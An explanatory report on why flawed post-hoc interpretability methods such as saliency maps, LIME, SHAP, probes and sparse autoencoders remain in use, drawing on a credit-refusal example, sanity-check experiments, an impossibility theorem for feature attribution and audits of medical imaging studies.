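# Why interpretability methods stay in use after their flaws are known

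## The methods, their known flaws and the possible reasons for continued use

An interpretability method is a procedure meant to show how or why an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces its outputs. Such methods are in demand because modern models are so large. A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights about why the network gave one answer and not another. Research on this problem, much of it called "explainable AI" (XAI), grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s. Most of the resulting methods are post-hoc, meaning that they compute an explanation for a finished model that wasn't designed to be understandable. Several of the best-known methods have since failed published tests, but there are at least five plausible reasons why researchers and companies still use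 them.

Suppose a US lender uses a model to predict the risk of default and refuses applicants who score above a cut-off. The lender must send each refused applicant a notice with the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses these notices as its case study. If the model is a neural network, the lender cannot simply look the reasons up.

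### What the methods produce

Feature attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to one output. For the refused applicant, the result might be a bar chart with missed payments at the top and recent credit inquiries below.

When the input is an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. Suppose the application includes a photograph of the house that secures the loan. The original technique, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), computes the gradient of the risk score for each pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Pixels with large gradients appear bright. Later variants average the gradients over noisy copies of the image, or along a path from a blank image to the original. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes these variants as attempts to produce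 clearer pictures. A developer might use such a map to check that the score depends on the house and not on an estate agent's watermark.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many copies of one input, here the loan application, swaps some entries in each copy for other values, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum, g, to the results by minimising the total of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies z, plus a penalty for complexity. Here f is the lender's model, and the weight π(z) shrinks as a copy moves away from the original application. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to trust a prediction, choose between models and repair bad ones. In one demonstration, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts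 about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME traced a prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the facts about the applicant as the players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the facts one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. A fact's score is its average change over every possible order. The scores and the average prediction add up exactly to the model's prediction: f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ, where φ₀ is the average prediction and each other φ is one fact's score. Lundberg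 and Lee proved that only one additive scheme has this property, gives missing facts a score of zero, and never lowers a fact's score when the model changes so that the fact contributes more.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a version of this for refusal notices, with an approved applicant's profile as the starting point. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule assigns 2 points each to the credit history and the credit use, so a notice that lists two reasons would give missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

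LIME can rank the same factors differently using the same numbers. If the user fits it (without the complexity penalty) only to the original application and to copies with one entry changed, the coefficients are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, and credit history and credit use rank highest. If the user gives every combination of changes equal weight, the coefficients are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, and those two factors rank lowest. Both calculations are correct. The user sets how far the copies may differ from the original, and here that setting determines which reasons the applicant hears.

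A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations, the long list of numbers each layer produces as the model processes an application. Even if the lender's form doesn't ask for the applicant's sex, a compliance team could train a probe to test whether the activations contain that information. High accuracy means that they do, but not that the risk score depends on it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the information may be a leftover that no later computation uses. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), for example, probes on a language model recovered the gender of the name at the end of a prompt with about 72% accuracy, although the names had no effect on the model's answers. Still, *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records a common belief that a linear probe reveals features the model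 uses.

Researchers have to choose a property before training a probe, but not before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original activations from that list. Each position in the list is called a "feature". *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers work out what a feature stands for by finding the inputs that activate it most strongly, or by altering it and watching what the model does. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) expressed the hope that researchers might one day have a complete list of a model's features and could then guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception.

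In lending, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) used SAE features to flag biased wording in loan texts, such as a line that described a single mother with irregular income as high-risk. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studied a language model that made mortgage decisions, using SAEs to look for features that differed between Black and White applicants with similar finances. Other experiments in the paper showed that demographic information affected the decisions, but the SAEs did not isolate it. Either the information was spread over many features or the SAEs were too small to capture it.

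### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many researchers conflate the two.

The loan example shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose the applicant's score depends mostly on her postcode, but the notice gives the reason as "high debt relative to income". That explanation would seem plausible to a loan officer, and perhaps to the applicant, but it is unfaithful. She may spend a year paying down debt with little effect on her score, and, as Shanklin and colleagues warn, a lender could use an innocuous reason like this to hide a decision based on a protected characteristic. Now suppose the score depends on whether she filled in the form in capital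 letters, and the notice gives that as the reason. This explanation is faithful but implausible, since most readers would take it for a software fault.

People can't tell by inspecting an explanation whether it is faithful to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a heat map over text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to rely on the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation.

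Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. Because their tests rest on different assumptions, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts measuring faithfulness as an open problem. The problem may be worse when language models write out their own reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback could make explanations less faithful.

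### What counts as a known flaw, and as persistence

A method's flaw is known if a published theorem, experiment or replication has demonstrated it, even if some of the method's users have never heard of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects examples for feature attribution, probes and SAEs, including plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton et al., 2025) sorts the published problems with LIME alone into five groups, one of which is that repeated runs on the same input can give different explanations.

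Persistence is continued use of a method, after publication of the flaw, for the purpose that the flaw undermines. Suppose the heat map over the house photograph is bright on the driveway. An analyst who puts the map into an audit file as proof that the model relied on the driveway is persisting, if the method has a published record of failing at this. Her colleague is not persisting if he uses the same map only to form a guess, such as that the model marks down houses with no car outside, and then tests it by editing a car into the picture and running the model again. If the score doesn't change, he drops the guess and has lost an hour. The same distinction applies to probes. A team may use one to show that the activations contain the applicant's sex, but not, on that evidence alone, to show that the refusal depended on it.

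In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) distinguished between using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses about programs that play video games and using them as evidence. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a saliency map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, which suggested that the program had learned to aim for such tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the highlighting did not carry over to the tunnel's new position. They also found 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about such programs. Those papers made 46 claims, only 3 of which came with further or more direct experiments. The claims show researchers treating a hint as a finding, but they are not cases of continued use after a flaw was known, because earlier tests of saliency maps had dealt with image classifiers and not with game-playing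 programs.

Citation counts are a poor measure of persistence for a similar reason. Knab and colleagues found 21,343 papers that cited the original LIME paper by January 2025, but a citation can come from a critic, someone repairing the method, or someone mentioning it in passing.

### Five candidate explanations

Publication incentives could keep a flawed method in use if researchers can publish papers by using or extending it but gain little by testing it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that papers can be accepted for methodological novelty alone, while reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". If incentives explain much of the continued use, papers that skip the known tests should do as well with reviewers as papers that run them. It would count against this explanation if engineers who never publish were just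 as likely to keep using flawed methods.

Flawed methods may also stay in use because the field lacks agreed definitions and standards. Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word "interpretability" has no agreed meaning, and Shanklin and colleagues show that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Someone whose method fails one test can then cite another that it passes. If this reason is correct, we would expect to find methods that fail one published test and pass a second, with defenders who cite the second. This reason would be much less convincing if a community agreed on a test, a popular method failed it, and people kept using the method as before.

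Social uptake means that people use a method because colleagues use it, a free software package includes it, its pictures look good in a presentation, or a customer or regulator has asked for "an explanation" without specifying what kind. By Chaszczewicz's account, the developers of the early saliency methods judged them by eye, so visual appeal played a part from early on. Surveys would support this explanation if they showed users choosing methods for ease or popularity more often than for evidence. The explanation would be weaker if a hard-to-use method with good test results became more widely used than an easy one that had failed.

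Users may not know about the flaws. Much of the criticism appears in conference papers that a bank's risk team, for example, may have no reason to read. If so, telling users about a failed test should change what they do. Papers that cite the criticism but still use the method for the purpose it calls into question would be evidence against this explanation. In *Position*, a paper on the foundations of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) doubt that lack of awareness is the main problem. They blame a mismatch between what explanations are for and how researchers test and deploy them.

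Finally, continued use may often be reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always expect to find some input on which it fails. They would rather ask when a method is faithful enough for a given task. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) goes further and puts usefulness for action ahead of accurate representation. However, using a map only to generate guesses does not count as persistence. This explanation must therefore cover people who use the method for the disputed purpose and are still right to, because the flaw is small in their setting or nothing better exists. If they are right, they should do that task better with the flawed method than with a simple baseline, such as a random explanation or none at all; otherwise, the defence fails for that task.

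All five reasons can apply at once, even to the same person, and some observations fit more than one. For example, "Everyone here uses SHAP" sounds like social uptake, but someone who had never heard of the criticism might say the same thing.

The evidence comes from theorems, controlled tests, counts of what published papers do, analyses of definitions, studies of the publication system, surveys, legal texts, experiments on users, the recent history of SAEs, and comparisons with other sciences. None of it directly measures why methods stay in use. An audit can count the papers that skip a test but can't show why the test was skipped, and the reasons people give in a survey may not be the reasons they acted on. A direct measurement would have to change one thing at a time. For instance, researchers could tell a random half of a bank's analysts about a failed test and check a year later which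 tools each half still used, and for what.

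## Theorems and controlled tests of the methods

Some published flaws follow mathematically from a method's definition. Others were found in experiments where researchers erased what a model had learned, or trained a model whose reasoning they knew in advance, and then examined the method's explanation. The strength of the evidence for a flaw affects whether a method stays in use, because continued use is easier to defend while experts still dispute the criticism.

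### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied two tests to the saliency methods that were popular at the time. The first replaces every weight in a trained image classifier with a random number. This erases what the network learned, so a saliency map that reflected that learning should change. The second test scrambles the training labels.

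Most of those methods modify the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid, and produces a blurred patch. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those two maps. Integrated gradients follows a path from a blank image to the actual one and multiplies its result by the change in each pixel.

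For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, a large network for classifying photographs, in 17 stages from output to input, computing new maps at each stage. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the tests on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps by eye and by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

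The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, since their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, lost their correlation with the original almost immediately. An analyst who displays only the size of the scores could easily miss this change.

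In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the digit's shape was still visible in the integrated gradients maps. The team compares this to randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans, where an explanation that stays the same could not have been explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

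A map can resemble the image even when the network has learned nothing, partly because some methods multiply the gradient by the image itself. Black pixels have the value zero, so they get a score of zero whatever the network does, and a white digit on a black background will appear in the map even if the gradient is noise. Edges also appear in maps from a network with a single random layer, because the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes mostly where the brightness changes. These maps look much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing filter that uses no model. In the lender's photograph of a house, such a map would trace the roof and windows whether or not the network had learned anything about houses.

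### The objection that the tasks confounded the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) disputes the verdict on guided backpropagation. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, a trained network should rely on the digit, but a random network may also respond most strongly to it because the picture contains nothing else. Both networks' saliency maps would highlight the digit, and both would be correct. Photographs with one centred object could have the same effect. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps.

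Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks on which a trained network and a random one should respond to different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle beside the digit and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. They also pasted together pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, labeled each pair based on only one of the two, and trained a network to about 77% accuracy. On all of these tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. On the tasks with several objects, its maps highlighted the relevant object.

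This refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but not the whole case against the method. Yona and Greenfeld examined only the weight test, not the label test, and they accept that nobody should debug a model with a method that is independent of it. On an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, the user still can't tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything, whatever the cause of the resemblance. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps that readers judge by eye, the kind of judgement Adebayo and colleagues had warned about.

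The reply also weakens passing as evidence that a method is good. If both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass once the task is right, passing is little help in deciding which is better. A method could use the weights only to seed a random number generator and draw a noise pattern from it. Its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed, so it would pass perfectly without explaining anything.

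Researchers still run the weight test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier with a built-in saliency map, finds that the maps before and after randomisation have low similarity, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the map depends on the weights.

### Shapley values and a feature the model ignores

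Whether SHAP credits a feature that the model never uses depends on a choice in its definition, and a two-feature example is enough to show this. For a set N of features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

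SHAP's formula comes from game theory, but the value function v has to be chosen separately. That choice determines how to fill in the missing details when the lender knows only some of an applicant's details. The marginal version of SHAP uses values from randomly chosen applicants. The conditional version uses values only from applicants who match on the known details.

Suppose x₁ records whether one credit bureau lists a missed payment, and x₂ is an exact copy of that entry from a second bureau. Half of applicants have the value 1 and half have 0. The model outputs x₁ and does not use x₂. The expected outputs for an applicant with (1, 1) are as follows.

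| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal version draws x₁ at random and gets 0.5. The conditional version looks only at applicants with x₂ = 1, all of whom also have x₁ = 1. With two features there are two possible orders, each with weight ½, so the marginal credits are

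φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

The conditional credits are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 and φ₂ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

Half the credit now goes to a column that the model ignores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same example to argue for the marginal version. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, and the marginal version measures what happens to the output when someone sets one input by hand and leaves the others alone.

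The effect also appears with real data. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. Another version takes its matching cases directly from the training data. If no two patients share an exact value on any feature, knowing any one feature identifies a single patient, and this version gives all ten features equal credit. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Lundberg and Lee's proof that only one additive scheme has the desired properties doesn't prevent these problems, because it applies only after someone has chosen v. Sundararajan and Najmi say that the variety of choices makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

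Defenders of the conditional version can reply that it measures something else, namely what a feature's value reveals about the output. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) restates the rule about ignored features so that a feature must get zero only if neither the model nor the distribution of the data depends on it. The copy in the example fails that condition, so its 0.25 does not break the restated rule. The marginal version has a problem too. To compute it, the lender must run the model on applicants who cannot exist, with a missed payment at one bureau and none in the exact copy, and the training data does not show how the model should treat them.

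The dispute also extends to the software. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, because the conditional version is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and wrote partly to stop people from "improving" the approximation. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) offers such an improvement, even though it calls it "very odd" to credit a feature that has no influence. The dispute is still open in 2026, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves the marginal one aside.

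If the lender's data includes the applicant's sex but the model doesn't use it, the conditional version of SHAP may still give sex a large score, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses sex directly. The same score might be useful to an auditor who wants to know whether refusals are correlated with sex. If a chart is labelled only "SHAP", the auditor can't tell which of these two questions the scores address.

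### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A more general problem would remain even with the right version of SHAP. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) considers someone who uses attribution scores to predict how the output would change if one feature changed. A refused applicant does this when she reads her notice and wonders whether to raise her income or pay off a credit card.

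The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over some reference data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), the score of feature j depends only on fⱼ. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their supporters often present these properties as a reason to trust them.

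The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously, or at least take many values, and the reference data to include some cases outside a small interval around the applicant's own value. The class of possible models must also include models that behave in any specified way inside the interval and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

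Now take any two ways in which the output might respond to feature j near the applicant, g₀ and g₁. For example, risk might rise with income under g₀ and fall under g₁. Let h be any rule that looks at the scores and decides between them. Its specificity, Spec, is the probability that it correctly answers g₀, for whichever g₀ model is hardest for it. Its sensitivity, Sens, is the same for g₁. The theorem states that

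Spec ≤ 1 − Sens.

A coin flip reaches this limit with Spec = Sens = ½, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

A model that uses only income shows why. Suppose the applicant's risk score is 60 and the average is 50. Completeness requires income's attribution to be the difference, 10. One model's risk curve might rise as it passes through her income, and another's might fall. If both give her 60, their curves can be adjusted far from her income so that both average 50, and the attribution is 10 in both cases. The proof uses linearity to extend this construction to models with many inputs.

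The theorem concerns guarantees across a whole class of models, and the methods might work better on the networks people train than on the hardest cases. Bilodeau and colleagues studied simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve, and proved that in one such setting the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also ran experiments on five small tabular datasets, one of them on credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and tested how well the methods could tell whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on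 images.

The paper also describes a 2021 study of entry rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on survival. The theorem undermines this inference, because a score near zero doesn't in general imply that changing the feature would have no effect. The study predates the theorem, so it isn't an example of a method staying in use after its flaws were known, but repeating the inference now would be harder to justify.

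A good deal remains possible. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. For very small changes, the plain gradient reliably separates features that matter from features that don't. For larger changes, the user can simply alter the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for this in the case of one feature. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, then n random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability at least

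1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and will raise no false alarms. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for instance, 22 runs give a probability of about 90%. The cost climbs steeply when several features change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, their example needs roughly 20,000 runs. A lender with a few dozen columns could easily afford to test them one at a time.

Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites it as showing that no attribution method meets intuitive requirements across broad classes of models, but the proof covers only methods that are complete and linear, which excludes the plain gradient. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions, with a single group of correlated features, so the problem isn't limited to complicated models. It also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for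 single features fail.

### Tests in which the right answer is known

A theorem about possible models doesn't show how often a heat map misleads in practice. To measure that, researchers need a network whose reasoning they already know. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) built such networks with a benchmark called SMERF. Its images are 64 pixels square, with a black background and up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The researchers controlled which objects determined the label, trained a network on the images, and checked that its answers changed only when the relevant objects changed.

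Kim and colleagues created seven kinds of reasoning. In the two simple kinds, the label depended on one object, such as the large box. The five complex kinds involved combinations of objects, such as a label that depended on the large box if the small box was present and on the letter otherwise. They then tested ten leading methods, some in several variants, and counted a map as a success if more than half of its total score fell on the objects that mattered.

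On simple reasoning, most methods passed this threshold on average. The exceptions included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the noisy-copies variant) and guided backpropagation. One variant of DeepLIFT was the only method to succeed on every combination of relevant and irrelevant objects. On complex reasoning, every method scored lower, and the best, including integrated gradients, barely reached the threshold on average. No method reached 0.5 in any complex setting on a stricter measure, the overlap between the brightest pixels and the relevant objects. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps. Results were worse when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background.

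The plain gradient passes the tests of Adebayo and colleagues but fails the easiest part of SMERF. Its scores depend on the weights, as they should, but are too spread out to single out one object. SMERF uses artificial images, which limits what its results can show about photographs or X-rays. Still, its tasks are easier than most real ones, so there is little reason to trust a method on lung X-rays if it can't find a white box on a black background.

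Doctors might depend on such maps when reading chest X-rays. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on networks that detect ten conditions. Two radiologists outlined each condition on the images, and three others did the same independently to provide a human standard. The best combination of method and network used Grad-CAM. Its overlap with the reference outlines was about a quarter worse than the human standard on average. On a looser measure, based only on whether the brightest point falls inside the outline, it was 29.4% worse. The gaps were largest for lung lesions, which are often small, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for the brightest point. However, Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on overlap for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) and consolidation.

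The networks were very good at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other support devices, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Either Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place or the networks were using some other sign that a device was present, and Saporta and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Their benchmark compares the map with the location of the disease rather than with whatever the network used, so it measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness. A faithful map would score badly, for example, if the network relied on a hospital's watermark.

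This makes the benchmark weaker evidence about faithfulness, but its warning to doctors who use the maps to find disease still holds. Harvard Medical School also published the warning outside specialist journals, under the headline *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, so ignorance is a slightly weaker excuse in radiology than elsewhere.

Clinicians can rate the same method much more favourably when the question is easier. In *PulmoX-Net*, which presents another chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for images the model had classified correctly. They found at least partial agreement with the expected region in 95% of the maps and gave an average plausibility rating of 4.39 out of 5. Partial agreement is an easy standard to meet, and the review left out images the model misclassified, where a doctor would most need a warning. The paper describes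 the maps as coarse localisation.

Saliency maps can also be manipulated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers have altered inputs to change the map without changing the prediction.

### Findings in a random language model

Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by randomising networks, and the same approach works for methods that read a model's internal activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a brain-scanning study of a dead fish, applies it to BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it knew nothing about language, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged each sentence's activations at every layer, found the main directions of variation, and checked whether each direction correlated with the review's sentiment.

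Some directions showed correlations at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. This is unsurprising, since 100 such tests on pure noise should produce about five significant results. The researchers deliberately left out the standard correction for multiple tests to show what a careless analysis would find, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after correction.

A simple probe trained on the same random activations predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. Correcting for multiple tests does not remove this result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, and a probe can learn that the numbers produced by "awful" tend to go with bad reviews. The probe's success therefore can't show that BERT had learned anything about sentiment. Sparse autoencoders have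 a similar problem, because they also produce interpretable-looking features in random networks.

The obvious remedy is to train the same probe on a random copy of the network and report the difference. When *The Dead Salmons* did this, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially. The comparison takes little compute. Twenty random copies are enough for a formal test at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, about 0.048. Another method, "amnesic" probing, removes a piece of information from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. This addresses the older complaint that finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

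### Where each flaw now stands

The table groups the flaws by how they affect a particular use, because the same method may fail at one task and work well for another.

| Use | Effect of the flaw | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a SHAP or integrated-gradients score as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed | Defeats it for neural networks, unless the user has further evidence about the model | Proved, with experiments that agree |
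| Treating credit from conditional SHAP as proof that the model reads a feature | Defeats it | Follows from the definition |
| Treating probe accuracy, without a random-network comparison, as proof of what training taught the model | Defeats it | Shown by experiment, with a cheap remedy |
| Judging by eye whether a saliency map reflects the trained model | Defeats it as evidence on its own | Not refuted by the reply to the sanity checks |
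| Using a saliency map to work out a rule that involves several objects | Limits it severely | Shown on artificial images |
| Using Grad-CAM to locate disease on a chest X-ray | Limits it, most of all for small lesions | Measured against radiologists, with the cause unknown |
| Rejecting guided backpropagation for every task | Disputed | The weight test depends on the task, and the label test stands |
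| Choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP | Disputed | Each version answers a different question |

A researcher who keeps using guided backpropagation can therefore cite a published defence, at least for tasks like those of Yona and Greenfeld. A bank that tells applicants to raise whichever figure has the largest SHAP score has a weaker defence. It would have to show that its model is simple enough that the theorem doesn't apply, or change the figure and rerun the model, in which case it would no longer need the SHAP score to justify the advice.

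## Counts and audits of published papers

If the criticism changed how researchers work, papers published after it should differ from earlier ones. Adebayo and colleagues published the sanity checks in 2018, Saporta and colleagues published the comparison with radiologists in 2021, and Bilodeau and colleagues published the impossibility theorem in 2022. Reviews of later papers in medicine and genomics show that the methods are still widely used, but they provide much less evidence about whether the people using them know about the flaws.

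### Use since the criticisms

*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) found 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied interpretability methods to CT, MRI, ultrasound and similar scans. Of these, 171 appeared from 2017 to 2023 and 200 appeared in 2024. Most of the studies (305) used only post-hoc methods, while 21 relied entirely on models designed to be understandable. Among these 305 studies, 163 used heat maps or other pictures, and 111 used feature importance scores, mainly SHAP. Grad-CAM and its close relatives accounted for 73 of the 163.

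The jump in 2024 is hard to interpret. Fotopoulos and colleagues ran their first search in January 2024 and added the 2024 papers in October 2025, so the first search may have missed late-2023 papers that the databases had not yet listed. Medical AI research was also growing, so the number of papers with a Grad-CAM map could rise even if the share of medical AI papers that include one fell. The review doesn't measure that share, but its counts do show that researchers kept using these methods after the criticism was published.

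Grad-CAM and similar maps were the most common choice in the early years, but SHAP has since caught up and in some years overtaken them. In CT studies, SHAP now leads by 50 to 29, while in mammography Grad-CAM leads by 19 to 3. One reason for the shift is that SHAP works on tables of tumour measurements, such as size and texture, where there is no image for a saliency map to highlight. Criticism of saliency maps is a less convincing explanation, because SHAP also had well-documented problems by then.

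It's also unclear how much of this counts as persistence. Grad-CAM passed both sanity checks, so the more relevant flaw is the one Saporta and colleagues measured: it locates disease poorly on chest X-rays. According to Fotopoulos and colleagues, researchers mostly use heat maps to show which regions influenced the network and to compare those regions with a radiologist's reasoning. That is close to the use Saporta and colleagues warned about. But only 8 of the 371 studies used ordinary X-rays, and the same error rates may not hold for MRI.

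A growing share of studies also report building models with these explanations at least partly into decision support systems, the software that advises doctors. The share was 6% (11 of 171) up to 2023 and 17% (34 of 200) in 2024. Few of the systems had reached routine clinical use.

The largest count in the natural sciences comes from genomics. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) counts 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 whose abstracts combined a term for interpretability with terms for machine learning and for genes, proteins or similar subjects. The total is probably somewhat inflated because the search accepted terms such as "attention mechanism", which often describes a part of the model rather than an explanation of it.

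### What counts of use and citations leave out

A count of papers that use SHAP does not show which teams knew about its flaws or whether their use of it was defensible. Suppose three teams each publish a SHAP chart for a model that predicts survival from lung cancer. The first has never heard of the impossibility theorem. The second knows the theorem and uses a linear model, for which the scores are reliable. The third also knows the theorem, but it has a neural network and still uses the chart to say what would happen if a patient's weight changed. A review would count three uses of SHAP, although only the second team made a choice that was both informed and defensible.

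Checking whether each team cites the critics would probably identify the two informed teams, but it couldn't separate the sound use from the unsound one. Some authors in medicine clearly know about the problem. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (2026) describes Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME as the dominant tools in oncology, and warns that post-hoc methods don't guarantee an explanation that matches the model's internal reasoning.

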